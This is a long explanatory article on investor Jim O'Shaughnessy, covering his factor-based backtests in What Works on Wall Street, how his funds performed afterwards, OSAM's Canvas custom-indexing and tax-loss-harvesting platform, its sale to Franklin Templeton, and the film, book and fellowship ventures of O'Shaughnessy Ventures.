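# Jim O'Shaughnessy: From Quantitative Investing to O'Shaughnessy Ventures and AI

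## Who is Jim O'Shaughnessy, and what did What Works on Wall Street show?

James Patrick O'Shaughnessy (born 24 May 1960 in Saint Paul, Minnesota) is an American investor, author and podcast host. He started O'Shaughnessy Capital Management in 1988 to advise pension funds. He published *Invest Like the Best* in 1994 and *What Works on Wall Street* in 1997, and from 1996 to 2000 he ran mutual funds that followed the second book's rules. He opened an online investment adviser, Netfolio, in 1999 and joined the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2001. He left in 2007 to found O'Shaughnessy Asset Management (OSAM), which the fund company Franklin Templeton agreed to buy in 2021. In 2022 he became executive chairman of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He launched his current company, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, in January 2023.

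O'Shaughnessy made his name in quantitative investing, which means choosing investments by fixed numerical rules instead of judging each one individually. Investors test a rule with a backtest, a calculation of how it would have performed on historical data. The rules rank stocks by factors, measurable traits such as a stock's price relative to the company's earnings. Another factor is momentum, a stock's recent price performance. Momentum investors buy stocks that have recently risen.

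### An argument about IBM

O'Shaughnessy traces all this to a family dinner. His grandfather had made a fortune in oil and put part of it into a foundation. The grandfather's five children were its trustees and met over dinner once a quarter. At one of these dinners, the teenage O'Shaughnessy listened to his father and his uncle John argue about whether IBM was a good company, mostly by discussing the man who ran it. He asked whether it might make more sense to look at IBM's earnings and what an investor had to pay for them. Neither man took the suggestion well. In 2024 he told the money manager Barry Ritholtz, in *Transcript*, that he was 17 at the time. A year later, in Ritholtz's *Jim O’Shaughnessy on Infinite Wisdom*, he was 16 and the year was 1976. The story rests on his word, though his birth date fits the second version.

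He then went to a research library in Saint Paul to check the idea. The S&P 500 had too many companies to copy out by hand, so he took the 30 in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and wrote down their prices, dividends, price-to-earnings ratios and book values going back to about 1935. The ten Dow stocks with the lowest price-to-earnings ratios did far better than the ten with the highest. He didn't say how large the gap was in either interview, and he gave different dates for the research, soon after the dinner in one and about 1980 in the other.

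O'Shaughnessy's hobby became a business through the board of the Saint Paul Chamber Orchestra, where at 25 he served with the general counsel of Control Data. The conglomerate had acquired a collection of pension plans along with the companies it bought, and it didn't know how well the plans' managers were doing. The lawyer promised to hire O'Shaughnessy if he started a firm. He told the investment-research site Stockopedia that he started it in 1987, though the usual date is 1988. He loaded the holdings of seven plans into a database and built a "clone" of each manager, a portfolio with the same factor profile, picked by rule. He wanted to measure how much the managers' own buying and selling added. About a year in, he says, the clones were beating the managers.

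*Invest Like the Best* taught readers to do the same at home. The reader looks up a favourite manager's stocks in a large database and finds the factors on which they differ most from the market as a whole. If the stocks have much lower price-to-earnings ratios than average and faster-growing profits, those two differences become screens, and the stocks that pass both make up the clone. When Ritholtz asked whether the clones won because they paid no fees, O'Shaughnessy instead credited their lack of emotion. He said a hangover or a fight with a spouse can lead a person to abandon the criteria, while a model keeps applying them. That may well be part of the reason, but a portfolio in a database also pays no management or brokerage fees, and he gave no figures that would separate the two explanations.

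### How the book tested its rules

O'Shaughnessy needed data on more than 30 stocks for *What Works on Wall Street*. Standard & Poor's owned Compustat, a database of American company accounts going back to the early 1950s, and by his account had never given an outsider access to all of it. He persuaded the company that independent research would help it sell the database.

He describes two precautions against fooling himself. First, he included companies that had since gone bankrupt or been taken over. Leaving them out creates survivorship bias, which makes a rule that selects cheap, troubled companies look safer than it was, because the rule is tested only on firms that survived. Second, he used each accounting figure only once investors could have known it. A company's results for the quarter ending 31 March might not have been public until May or June, so a backtest that trades on them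 in March uses information investors didn't yet have. He told Ritholtz that some early academic studies made both mistakes.

After that, each strategy mechanically ranks every stock on a factor, buys the best-scoring group, holds it for a year, then ranks again and replaces stocks that no longer qualify. For the fourth edition (2011), he started a new portfolio every month and held each for a year, so that no result depended on a single lucky starting date. He also counted how often each strategy beat its benchmark over rolling periods of several years, a frequency he calls the base rate. Steve LeCompte's *A Few Notes on What Works on Wall Street* lists 16 company characteristics that the fourth edition examines over periods starting in 1926 or 1963. O'Shaughnessy left trading costs out of the returns and suggested that readers subtract as much as 1 percent for the gap between buying and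 selling prices in the earlier decades.

In an interview with Spencer Greenberg (2025), *Avoiding major investment mistakes*, O'Shaughnessy used a food truck to explain why a low price-to-earnings ratio matters. The truck makes a profit of $100,000 a year and the owner wants $10 million for it, which is a ratio of 100. At that rate of profit, the buyer would need a century to get the money back. He argued that nobody would take the deal, yet people pay such multiples for shares when the story about the company is good enough.

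### The main strategies and their numbers

The first edition's two best-known recipes were Cornerstone Value and Cornerstone Growth. An investor following the value recipe starts with large companies other than utilities, requires above-average cash flow and sales at least 50% above average, and buys the 50 with the highest dividend yield. The growth recipe, despite the name, begins with a value test: the company's market value must be less than 1.5 times its annual sales. Its earnings must also be up on the previous year and its share price up over three and six months. The investor then buys the 50 stocks with the best twelve-month return. (These are the rules as the funds' later owner applied them, which differ slightly from the book's.)

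LeCompte's *Out-of-Sample Test of What Works on Wall Street* reports that the value recipe returned 15% a year and the growth recipe 18% from 1952 to 1994, compared with 8.3% for the S&P 500. The S&P 500 figure looks wrong. In a copy of the first edition's results posted by the blogger stockjock2 (2007), the index returned 11.38% a year and turned $10,000 into $1,027,827, which is about what 11.38% compounds to over 43 years. At 8.3%, it would have reached only about $308,000. So the recipes' advantage was closer to 4 and 7 percentage points a year than to 7 and 10. That is still a very large advantage, because at 18% the same $10,000 grows to more than $12 million.

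The fourth edition's star was Trending Value. The Cornerstone recipes had leaned on one valuation measure each; here every stock gets a score from 1 to 100 on each of six:

- price-to-sales, price-to-earnings, price-to-book and price-to-cash-flow;
- operating earnings relative to the value of the whole company, debt included;
- shareholder yield, which is dividends plus share buybacks relative to the company's market value.

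The composite is the average of the six. The investor keeps the best-scoring tenth of the market and buys the 25 stocks in that group that have risen most over six months. O'Shaughnessy's own column, quoted in The Reformed Broker's *Trending Value (or how to crush the market)* (2011), reports a return of 20.58% a year since 1963, against 10.71% for his broad universe of stocks, with slightly lower volatility (17.69% against 18.26%). Still, Quant Investing's *O'Shaughnessy trending value investment strategy* gives the largest fall from a peak as 50.5%.

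O'Shaughnessy Asset Management's *Expected Rates of Return* reports another set of his backtests, covering 50-stock portfolios from the end of 1963 to the end of 2005, before costs. All stocks together returned 12.08% a year.

| Ratio used to rank | 50 cheapest stocks | 50 most expensive stocks |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Price-to-sales | 15.59% | −2.60% |
| Price-to-earnings | 14.97% | 6.89% |
| Price-to-cash-flow | 15.65% | 3.61% |

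Buying the cheapest stocks by price-to-sales added 3.5 percentage points a year to returns, while buying the most expensive subtracted nearly 15. On these figures, the ratios were much better at identifying stocks to avoid than stocks to buy. This matters because an ordinary investor can avoid bad stocks but can't profit from their poor returns. *Facts about Formulaic Value Investing*, a sceptical study of such ratios, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds little compelling evidence that buying US stocks that look cheap on simple measures gives superior returns. It finds some evidence that expensive small companies do badly, but casts doubt on whether anyone could profit from this, because their stocks are hard to trade and expensive to borrow.

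### What he changed his mind about

In the first edition, O'Shaughnessy named price-to-sales the best single value measure. He later called that "a rookie error" because the best ratio depends on the years tested. He got the idea of combining ratios from someone else's paper, which showed that price-to-sales worked better together with price-to-earnings. Jim and his son Patrick used Ford at the end of 2007 as an example in a commentary (O'Shaughnessy and O'Shaughnessy, 2011). The stock looked cheap on price-to-sales but very expensive on most other measures, so it scored 75 on the composite, where lower scores are better.

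In the third edition, O'Shaughnessy replaced dividend yield with shareholder yield because companies had started returning cash through buybacks. He says readers resisted the change because dividends are easier to understand. Price-to-book, which compares a company's market value with the net assets on its balance sheet, was still one of the six measures in 2011. Some years later, he told Stockopedia that it was "broken" because the economy had changed, citing work by his OSAM colleague Travis Fairchild.

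O'Shaughnessy found an exception to momentum. After the market fell 40% or more, the stocks with the worst six- or twelve-month returns did far better than those with the best. He thinks this happens because a crash drags down good companies along with bad ones, and buyers rush back to the good ones in the recovery. That is plausible, but the market has rarely fallen that far, so the exception rests on a handful of episodes.

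### The funds after publication

Anyone who runs a backtest already knows how the past turned out. The Aleph Blog's *Book Review* argued that the title should have been "What Has Worked on Wall Street". LeCompte worries about data snooping in the fourth edition, because if you try enough characteristics and combinations on the same records, some will look very good by luck. The remedy is to test the rules on data the researcher had not seen. O'Shaughnessy did this by opening two mutual funds in November 1996, about when the book appeared, each holding 50 stocks chosen by the Cornerstone rules. About $600 million came to his firm after publication, by his account without a single salesman. He sold the funds to Hennessy in 2000, and Hennessy continued to run them by formula.

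The table combines the funds' own report, with a covering letter by O'Shaughnessy (1999), and LeCompte's later comparison with index funds.

| Fund and period | $10,000 became | Same sum in a comparable index |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Growth, Nov 1996–Sep 1999 | $14,306 | $13,047 (Russell 2000) |
| Value, Nov 1996–Sep 1999 | $12,910 | $14,444 (Lipper Multi-Cap Value) |
| Growth, May 2000–Jul 2013 | $21,874 | $25,713 (Russell 2000 fund) |
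| Value, May 2000–Jul 2013 | $22,231 | $20,205 (Russell 1000 Value fund) |

Each fund beat its index once and trailed it once. Both did badly against the S&P 500 in the early years, as $10,000 in that index grew to $19,093 by September 1999. In the year to March 1999, the growth fund lost 15.51% and the value fund 3.21%, while the S&P gained almost 19%. O'Shaughnessy told shareholders in O'Shaughnessy Funds' *Semi-Annual Report* (1999) that the market was rewarding everything that had historically led to disaster, and that he saw the first signs of a turn back to cheap and smaller stocks. He was roughly right. Kiplinger's *Score One for the Machines* later reported a five-year stretch in which Cornerstone Growth made 18% a year, exactly matching the backtest.

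Over the thirteen years to 2013, the growth fund returned 6.1% a year against 7.4% for its index fund, and the value fund returned 6.3% against 5.5%. Fees explain some of this. In October 1999, according to a shareholder letter from O'Shaughnessy Funds, the growth fund charged 1.16% a year and the value fund 1.57%. If fees stayed near those levels, then before fees the growth fund roughly matched its index fund and the value fund beat its own by more than two percentage points a year. That is a respectable result for Cornerstone Value, but Cornerstone Growth, the strategy with the spectacular backtest, no longer had an advantage.

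More recent evidence is limited. Validea, a stock-screening company, reports that its version of the rules, the *James P. O'Shaughnessy Portfolio*, has gained 818.4% since 2003, putting it 156.3% ahead of the market. Over more than two decades, that lead amounts to less than one percentage point a year. The returns are also modeled, with no actual trading, and use the portfolio size and trading frequency that performed best.

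### Does publishing a rule destroy it?

Several firms that wanted to hire O'Shaughnessy in the 1990s read the manuscript and made it a condition that he not publish it. He refused, believing that people would not follow the rules even if he took out full-page advertisements for them. He told Greenberg that traders eliminate mathematical anomalies as soon as they hear of them, but that behavioural anomalies survive because they come from the way people are. Readers would write to complain that he had given away a factor they were getting rich on, then accuse him of misleading them after one bad quarter. In *O'Shaughnessy 2.0*, a commentary from 2007, he wrote, "Unless we fundamentally see a change in human nature, this opportunity will continue."

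Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny agree with part of this. They argue that cheap stocks earn more because buyers exploit the mistakes of typical investors, not because the stocks are riskier. The economist Burton Malkiel, in *Potshots at the Efficient-Market Theory and Why They Miss*, offers a counterexample that O'Shaughnessy had tested himself: the "Dogs of the Dow", the ten Dow stocks with the highest dividend yields. O'Shaughnessy tested them back to the 1920s and found that they beat the index by 2 to 3 percentage points a year. By the mid-1990s investors had put more than $20 billion into funds based on the strategy, and for the rest of the decade the Dogs trailed the market. Malkiel blames the strategy's popularity, but it is hard to be sure because the late 1990s were bad for nearly every strategy that bought unfashionable shares.

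Linnainmaa and Roberts (2016) ran a cleaner test in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*. They took factors built from company accounts, as O'Shaughnessy's value ratios are, and measured their returns before and after the period covered by the original studies. Average returns were lower in both. Investors in the earlier years could not have been copying research that did not yet exist, so competition cannot explain the lower returns in those years. Linnainmaa and Roberts conclude that most such factors were spurious.

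O'Shaughnessy's appeal to human nature also doesn't explain why the strategy earned less in the funds than in its backtest. A mutual fund's published return is the return to someone who bought on the first day and never sold, so impatient shareholders do not lower it, and a formula picked the stocks. His point about impatience is a good explanation of why an investor might earn less than the strategy itself.

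O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz in 2024 that "value actually works", but conceded that it "hasn't for a long time". A year later, he told Greenberg it was short-sighted to conclude that value was finished, and said he still used factors to invest his own money in public markets. But for savers with no passion for picking stocks, he recommended the cheapest available fund that tracks the global stock market.

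## How did his firms lead to Canvas and the sale to Franklin Templeton?

In April 1999, O'Shaughnessy published a piece predicting that 85% of the internet companies then on the market would fail, and a few months later he started an internet company himself.

### Netfolio and Bear Stearns

Netfolio sold what it called "personal funds", in which each customer owned stocks directly rather than owning shares in a common pool, as mutual fund investors do. It used O'Shaughnessy's quantitative models to choose stocks that suited the customer's time horizon and tolerance for risk. He told Ritholtz that a customer who objected to smoking could exclude Philip Morris, and the next stock that met the model's criteria would replace it.

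O'Shaughnessy sold his two mutual funds in June 2000 to concentrate on the new company. "The era of communal bathing in the financial services industry is over," he said in InvestmentNews' *A new do-it-yourself fund*, and he expected personal funds to replace the mutual fund business. The consultant Geoff Bobroff doubted this, estimating that only 15% to 20% of investors wanted to make their own decisions. He said even those investors wanted some professional management once they had more than $100,000. Investors put $131 billion into mutual funds between March and July that year, 50% more than in the same months of 1999.

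Netfolio closed on 14 September 2001. O'Shaughnessy gives two reasons: the technology wasn't quite ready, and he had designed the service for the public when he should have sold it to financial advisers. The second reason fits Bobroff's objection, since an adviser can make the choices that most clients would rather not make. The collapse in internet stocks, which O'Shaughnessy had forecast, probably hurt the business too.

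Before it ended, Netfolio chose stocks for three Canadian funds that carried O'Shaughnessy's name and held about $188 million. According to Financial Planning's *Netfolio Founder Lands Post With Bear Stearns*, Bear Stearns Asset Management took over that work and hired him as a senior managing director. Many of the bank's brokers had put clients into internet stocks and done badly. He persuaded the head of private client services to offer them packaged, rule-based portfolios through separately managed accounts, in which the client owns the individual stocks. The range eventually grew to about ten portfolios. He says the brokers liked having an explicit reason for each client's portfolio. By his own account, his group ran about $14 billion by the time he left, some 70% of the division's assets in ordinary stock portfolios.

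He left Bear Stearns in 2007, and the bank collapsed the following March. Reporters assumed he had seen the crisis coming, and one spent an hour and a half trying to get him to admit it, but he has always denied it. He told Ritholtz that talks with the bank had begun many months before the crisis, that the parting was friendly, and that he wanted to be an entrepreneur again. He also wanted to work only on quantitative investing, and Bear Stearns had managers of many kinds. His account is believable, because spinning a division out of a bank takes a long time to negotiate.

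The spin-out became OSAM. He had started an earlier firm, O'Shaughnessy Capital Management, in 1988, and some web pages give that year as OSAM's start. In its publicity, OSAM counts from 1996, when the team first managed clients' money.

### How internal software became a product

OSAM opened just before stocks fell by about half. O'Shaughnessy doubted that the firm would sell many stock portfolios after that, so he had the team work on technology. Franklin Templeton's *Custom Indexing* describes how OSAM replaced software it had bought from other companies with its own research and trading systems, which it built piece by piece. O'Shaughnessy's son Patrick, later OSAM's chief executive, oversaw the project, which took years.

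O'Shaughnessy credits Patrick with the idea of selling financial advisers access to the system OSAM had built to run its own portfolios. Patrick walked into his office one day and said they had been "using the death star to kill a mouse". He brought up Netfolio and compared the idea to Amazon Web Services, through which Amazon rents out computing power. The plan revived Netfolio's idea without its two stated faults, because the technology now worked and the customers were professionals.

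OSAM announced Canvas in September 2019 and launched it at the end of that year with nine advisory firms. People O'Shaughnessy knew in venture capital had told him to start small, with advisers who would be frank about what they disliked. Ritholtz's firm was among the first testers and had more than $1 billion on the platform by 2024, so he knows Canvas well but is hardly neutral about it. OSAM's *Custom Indexing Leader Canvas Surpasses $1 Billion in AUM* reports that the platform passed $1 billion in assets after its first year and that advisers had customized more than 70% of the accounts.

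### What the adviser sets and what Canvas buys

Canvas is a form of direct indexing, in which an investor owns the stocks in an index individually instead of buying an index fund. O'Shaughnessy prefers the term custom indexing. He says the older products produced reams of paper and were really only about tax, while Canvas lets an adviser combine indexes with OSAM's factor strategies and adjust the mix for each client. The difference is real but easy to overstate, since Franklin Templeton now describes Canvas in its publicity as offering "traditional direct indexing".

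An advisory firm begins by making templates that reflect its own views on investing. For each client, the adviser then chooses:

- how much to hold in stocks and bonds, and in which countries and sizes of company;
- which indexes to track and which factors to favour;
- which companies or industries to leave out, reduce or increase;
- a tax budget, meaning the taxable gains the client will accept.

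OSAM's software turns these settings into a list of individual stocks, and OSAM's staff do all the trading. The adviser can see how much each holding has gained or lost.

O'Shaughnessy counted more than 58 settings that advisers could use for social and environmental preferences alone. He thought it would be arrogant to decide for clients what counted as ethical. One religious institution refused to own any company that did anything to animals with eyes, while another client wanted more women on boards. Ritholtz says his own clients most often ask to avoid guns and tobacco. Advisers can also use the same settings for clients who have too much money in one industry, for example by leaving technology stocks out of a Google employee's portfolio.

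Ritholtz and O'Shaughnessy both expected these uses to sell Canvas and put tax savings last. Ritholtz says he had the order "exactly backwards", and O'Shaughnessy agrees that OSAM did too. Advisers were also less eager than O'Shaughnessy had expected to take up the service for people with large holdings of their employer's stock.

### How tax-loss harvesting works

Tax-loss harvesting means selling holdings that have fallen, using the losses to offset taxable gains, and buying similar holdings. Suppose a client puts $1 million into 200 stocks, $5,000 in each. Over the next year, 20 of them fall 40% and the other 180 rise 10%. Canvas sells the 20 losers for $3,000 each, which realizes $40,000 of losses, and spends the $60,000 on similar stocks. If the client has $40,000 of gains from selling something else and pays 20% tax on them, the losses save $8,000, or 0.8% of the original investment.

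Now suppose the client had held the same 200 stocks through a single fund. The fund would be up 5%, because the winners gained $90,000 and the losers lost $40,000. The client would own only shares in the fund, so they would have no loss to sell. *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss-Harvesting Alpha* (Chaudhuri, Burnham and Lo, 2020) points out that US law bars mutual funds from passing losses on individual stocks through to shareholders. Fund investors often miss this opportunity, because an average of 31% of stocks lose money even in years when the market rises, according to OSAM's *Investors Leave Returns on the Table Without Active Tax Management*.

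Much of the $8,000 in tax is only postponed. The client paid $100,000 for the original 20 stocks but $60,000 for their replacements, and future gains are measured from the $60,000. If the replacements climb to $100,000 and the client sells them, the client owes $8,000 in tax on the $40,000 gain. Until then, the client in effect has an interest-free loan from the government and keeps whatever the money earns. Morningstar's *Taking Tax-Loss Harvesting to the Next Level* attributes most of the benefit to this kind of deferral. The saving can become permanent if the client's later tax rate is lower, or if the client dies still owning the stock, because American heirs generally owe no tax on gains that built up during the owner's lifetime.

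Under the US wash-sale rule, an investor can't yet claim the loss on a stock if they buy the same security, or a "substantially identical" one, within 30 days before or after selling it. Canvas therefore has to replace the stock with one from a different company that will behave much like it. O'Shaughnessy says the replacement comes from the same strategy and calls it the "nearest neighbor", a stock that leaves the portfolio's overall measurements almost unchanged. The software has to do this while monitoring every client's portfolio. The adviser can turn harvesting up, down or off, since it has no benefit in a retirement account that pays no tax on gains.

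### How much is it worth?

Ritholtz says that an investor with a dozen mutual funds might typically get 0.1% or 0.2% of the portfolio from harvesting, and that he hoped Canvas would deliver 0.5% or 0.6%. When the market fell 34% in early 2020, he says, clients got 2%, 3% or 4%. He doesn't make clear whether these figures are the losses themselves or the tax they saved, and the difference is large. In the example above, losses equal to 4% of the portfolio saved 0.8% in tax.

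He may well mean the tax saved. At a 20% tax rate, saving 2% to 4% of the portfolio requires losses of 10% to 20%. Canvas had opened only months before the crash, so clients who came in with cash had bought near the top and would have had losses on nearly everything.

For an ordinary year, the independent estimate is a better guide. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied harvesting to the 500 largest US stocks from 1926 to 2018 and found a benefit of 1.08% a year before trading costs. Their earlier manuscript put it at 1.10% and gives more detail:

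| Case | Benefit per year |
| :--- | ---: |
| 1926–2018, no wash-sale rule | 1.10% |
| Same, after estimated trading costs | 0.94% |
| Same, with sale proceeds held in cash for a month to obey the wash-sale rule | 0.85% |
| Same, with one 35% tax rate on all gains | 0.51% |
| 1926–1949 only | 2.29% |
| 1949–1972 only | 0.57% |
| 1995–2018 only | 0.83% |

The period that includes the Great Depression has by far the largest benefit, which supports Ritholtz's claim that a crash can produce unusually big savings. But Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that losses are largest when investors are least likely to have gains to offset.

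Two of their assumptions also raise the average benefit. They tax short-term gains at 35% and long-term gains at 15%, so a loss is worth most to someone with short-term gains to offset. When they taxed both at 35%, the benefit fell by more than half. They also assume that the investor adds new money equal to 1% of the portfolio every month. That money buys stocks at current prices, and some of those stocks soon fall, creating new losses. An investor who puts in one lump sum and adds nothing will gradually run out of losses as the holdings rise above what they cost. That investor should expect a long-run benefit of less than 1% a year, before paying the adviser and OSAM.

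Clients who need to realize a large taxable gain benefit most. Ritholtz describes people with $5 million who hold $4 million of it in one or two stocks and won't diversify because of the tax bill. His firm planned to sell those holdings down over three to five years, using harvested losses to offset the gains, and he says the losses of 2020 cut the time by about half.

### The sale

OSAM was not for sale in 2021 when someone from Franklin Templeton called, in what O'Shaughnessy remembers as almost a cold call. Patrick spoke with them and reported that Franklin was very interested in Canvas. His father asked whether Franklin wanted to use it, but Franklin wanted to buy it.

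Franklin had reasons to hurry. Over the previous year, Morgan Stanley, BlackRock, Charles Schwab and Vanguard had all bought companies with similar technology. Roger Paradiso, who ran the relevant division at Franklin, knew from experience how long such platforms took to build. In RIA Intel's *The Market Was Moving Fast So Franklin Templeton Leapt at O’Shaughnessy*, he says Franklin considered improving its own system or finding a partner before deciding to buy. Franklin also needed new money, as clients had withdrawn a net $14.2 billion in the year to July 2021, according to ThinkAdvisor.

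O'Shaughnessy says he and Patrick wanted custom indexing to become a new category of investing and thought a small firm couldn't do that. Patrick O'Shaughnessy (2021), in *A Letter to Clients On Franklin Templeton Acquisition*, added that Franklin had a record of letting the firms it bought run independently. The state of OSAM's older business may also have mattered, though neither man mentioned it. In August 2021 the firm managed $6.4 billion, less than half of the $14 billion O'Shaughnessy says his group ran at Bear Stearns. US stocks had nearly tripled since 2007, and he says the firm kept its Bear Stearns accounts, so unless the $14 billion figure is too high, clients had withdrawn a great deal of money.

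The companies announced the deal on 30 September 2021 but didn't disclose the price. Franklin Templeton (2022) announced its completion on 4 January 2022, when OSAM had more than 40 staff and $6.5 billion under management, over $2 billion of it in Canvas. InvestmentNews' *Franklin Templeton buys $6.4 billion money manager O’Shaughnessy* notes that BlackRock had paid $1 billion for Aperio, which managed about $36 billion. At the same ratio of price to assets, OSAM would have cost about $180 million. This is a rough guide at best, since Franklin was mainly buying software and its prospects.

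### Canvas since the sale

Canvas has grown about sixteenfold since then. The table draws on Franklin Templeton's announcement (2021), a later company brochure, the company's current page for the business, and *Franklin Resources Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Walen, 2026). The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Date | Canvas | Whole firm | Outside Canvas |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
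| 31 August 2021 | $1.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 30 September 2025 | $16.4 billion | $20.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $32.6 billion | $35.1 billion | $2.5 billion |

All of the growth came from Canvas. The factor portfolios that OSAM sells on their own, which are based directly on *What Works on Wall Street*, shrank during a long rise in the market. Some of that money may have moved into Canvas, where advisers can choose the same strategies. Still, Franklin's chief commercial officer names direct indexing and tax optimization as the main sources of growth and doesn't mention factors.

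Canvas added $16.2 billion in the year to September 2026, of which $13.2 billion was new money from clients. Franklin has doubled its target for 2029 to $100 billion. O'Shaughnessy, who made a similar prediction in 2000, thinks that in ten years people may find it hard to believe anyone bought packaged products. Investors still buy them, even at Franklin, whose exchange-traded funds took in $27.5 billion in the year to September 2026, about twice as much as Canvas.

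The main recent addition is for portfolios that have run out of tax losses. In September 2025, Franklin Templeton introduced long-short strategies, beginning with a version called 130/30 (Franklin Templeton, 2025). For every $100 the client invests, the portfolio holds $130 of stocks and sells short another $30, meaning it borrows those stocks, sells them and must buy them back later. A short position loses money when the stock goes up, so the portfolio can produce tax losses even in a rising market. In exchange, the client takes on borrowing and its costs. Walen reports that this part of the business is still at an early stage.

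The O'Shaughnessys no longer run OSAM. Jim retired from the firm on 31 December 2022, and by 2024 Patrick was chairman emeritus. Franklin promised at the time of the sale to keep the OSAM brand. The name survives, but the product once called O'Shaughnessy Micro Cap is now Franklin Templeton Micro Cap Factor. As part of the deal, Jim agreed that his next company would not manage money for outsiders, though it can still invest its own.

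## What is O'Shaughnessy Ventures, and where does Infinite Loops fit in?

Well before he sold his last company, O'Shaughnessy had a theory about what the next one should do. He told Ritholtz in 2024 that it took shape around 2017 or 2018, when he saw business methods that had worked for decades start to fail, alarming the people who relied on them. He calls this the Great Reshuffle. He says it happened because the internet, online platforms and new software made better business models possible in many industries at about the same time, while established companies kept to the old ones.

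To decide where to act on this, O'Shaughnessy asked which of the industries that fascinated him had "the greatest arbitrage ability", by which he meant the gap between how an industry works and how it could work with tools already on sale. He chose publishing because he thinks publishers still follow the rules of the 1920s and pay authors very little. Film appealed to him because a newcomer can now shoot on a phone, edit on a laptop and release the film online, yet Hollywood still hires almost like a guild. He also decided to fund individuals because he can now find a genius in Bangladesh he would once never have heard of.

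This is a much looser argument than anything in *What Works on Wall Street*. O'Shaughnessy doesn't rank industries by the size of the gap or count how often newcomers with better tools win, and he considered only industries he already liked. The theory is also so broad that it is hard to think what evidence would count against it. O'Shaughnessy Ventures' *6 Life Lessons From Jim O'Shaughnessy* lists as symptoms people leaving corporate jobs to become creators and people taking up self-improvement. His own career is mixed evidence, since he was right about the gap with Netfolio and still lost, then won with Canvas.

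### When the company began

Most accounts date O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV) to January 2023, and Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, also gives 2023. But OSV invested in Stability AI in October 2022. O'Shaughnessy most likely used OSV to hold his own investments at first, then opened it as a working company after retiring from OSAM. Wikipedia's *James O'Shaughnessy (investor)* cites a June 2022 news story about his plan to retire at the end of that year, so he had months to prepare.

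The company grew in stages. The Fort's *Jim O'Shaughnessy*, a podcast listing from his time at Stability AI, names four parts: Infinite Adventures (venture capital), Infinite Films, Infinite Media and the fellowships. By 2024 O'Shaughnessy was launching a publisher, Infinite Books. O'Shaughnessy Ventures now calls itself "a family office investment and holding company". A family office manages one family's wealth. The website lists a core team of ten, and the staff work remotely from several countries. O'Shaughnessy puts a senior person in charge of each part and approves big changes.

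### Investing without outside investors

A venture capital fund raises money from outside investors and has to return it with a profit. Most of the start-ups it backs will fail or do modestly, so it looks for companies that could each repay the whole fund. If a $200 million fund owns 10% of a start-up when it is sold, the sale price must be $2 billion for the fund's share to reach $200 million. A company with $10 million a year in sales might be an excellent business, but it would make almost no difference to the fund's results.

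O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV) uses its own capital, so it can back work that venture capitalists would turn down. In *The Last Human Chief Of Staff*, O'Shaughnessy told his chief of staff, Jean-Marc Daecius, that no venture capitalist would touch some of the software OSV is developing because the market is too small. He sees this as an edge. He also thinks the average founder spends perhaps 60% of their time raising money and keeping investors informed, which he doesn't have to do. Primary's *Jim O’Shaugnessy on The Great Arbitrage* reports that he calls himself an "Anti-VC VC".

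The advantage is real, but an investor who accepts smaller markets needs more of the companies to succeed. Venture funds insist on huge markets because one enormous success can cover dozens of failures. OSV also pays for its films, books and grants from the same family money. Because it has no outside investors, it doesn't have to report returns to anyone. O'Shaughnessy spoke enthusiastically to Ritholtz about several of his investments, including Wand, which makes software for graphic artists, but he gave no returns, so an outsider can't tell whether the strategy works.

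### Films and books

Infinite Films gives everyone who works on a film a fixed percentage of its revenue, but only after the film has earned back what it cost to make. Hollywood studios offer similar shares, known as back-end points, mostly to stars and directors, and are notorious for accounting that makes successful films appear unprofitable. O'Shaughnessy promises to deduct only the cost of making the film, which makes his contract fairer.

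The company started with documentaries. O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz in 2025 that one of the first, *Flipside*, premiered at the Toronto Film Festival, got excellent reviews and found a distributor. Infinite Films has since begun commissioning documentaries from younger directors.

Infinite Books also shares profits. Authors typically keep 70% of the royalties after costs, and in 2024 O'Shaughnessy said the share would always be above 50%, depending on how much work the author wanted the company to do. The words "after costs" matter a great deal. Suppose a hardback has a cover price of $25, shops pay the publisher $12 for each copy, printing takes $3 of that, and editing, design and marketing cost $30,000. Compare the author's 70% with a flat conventional royalty of 10% of the cover price:

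| Copies sold | Profit after costs | Author's 70% | Conventional royalty |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 4,000 | $6,000 | $4,200 | $10,000 |
| 20,000 | $150,000 | $105,000 | $50,000 |

On these invented but reasonable numbers, the author earns more under the 70% deal only after selling about 5,500 copies, and most books sell fewer than that. The deal suits authors who are confident of an audience or whose books are cheap to produce. O'Shaughnessy is trying to lower production costs with AI. He says OSV can still make "a great deal of money" on its 30%, but he gave Ritholtz no sales figures.

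The publisher, Infinite Books, tests alternative covers on readers before choosing one, a habit O'Shaughnessy brought from quantitative investing. In a recent test, the whole team hated the winning cover. O'Shaughnessy's rule is that the market is right when he disagrees with it.

He tells the story of his own book, *Two Thoughts*, the same way. He has copied quotations into notebooks since he was about 21, and on a whim he began posting them on Twitter, two at a time from the same person. Readers asked for a newsletter, and the newsletter's readers said they would buy a book. His co-author, Vatsal Kaushik, who was the podcast's first employee, checked who had said what. Gillespie (2025), in *Don't Squander This Age of Innovation*, says the people quoted range from Sam Adams and Ludwig von Mises to Frank Zappa.

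A line often attributed to Eleanor Roosevelt was actually by a little-known friend of hers. When O'Shaughnessy posted it to his staff under Roosevelt's name, he got many approving emojis. When he then posted it under the friend's name, he got no response. He took this as proof that people respond to the famous name, but his staff had also just read the same sentence, which may partly explain their silence.

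The publisher has since released books well outside O'Shaughnessy's own interests. In 2026 it published *Shooting Up*, fund manager Jonathan Tepper's memoir of growing up among heroin addicts.

### Fellowships and grants

OSV's fellows receive up to $100,000 over a year to work on one project, while its grantees receive about $10,000. OSV started the fellowships in 2023 and added the grants that August, choosing five grantees from the fellowship applicants, according to *O'Shaughnessy Ventures Launches Grants Program* (2023).

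OSV takes no share of what recipients make, and its *O'Shaughnessy Fellowships* says that fellows keep "100% ownership". Nor does OSV ask for the first chance to invest if a project becomes a company. O'Shaughnessy reasons that if a fellow built something valuable and took it to another investor, OSV would have picked the wrong person. OpenGrants, a directory of funders, says OSV prefers fellows to spend at least 40 hours a week on the project and ideally more than 60, though they needn't quit their jobs.

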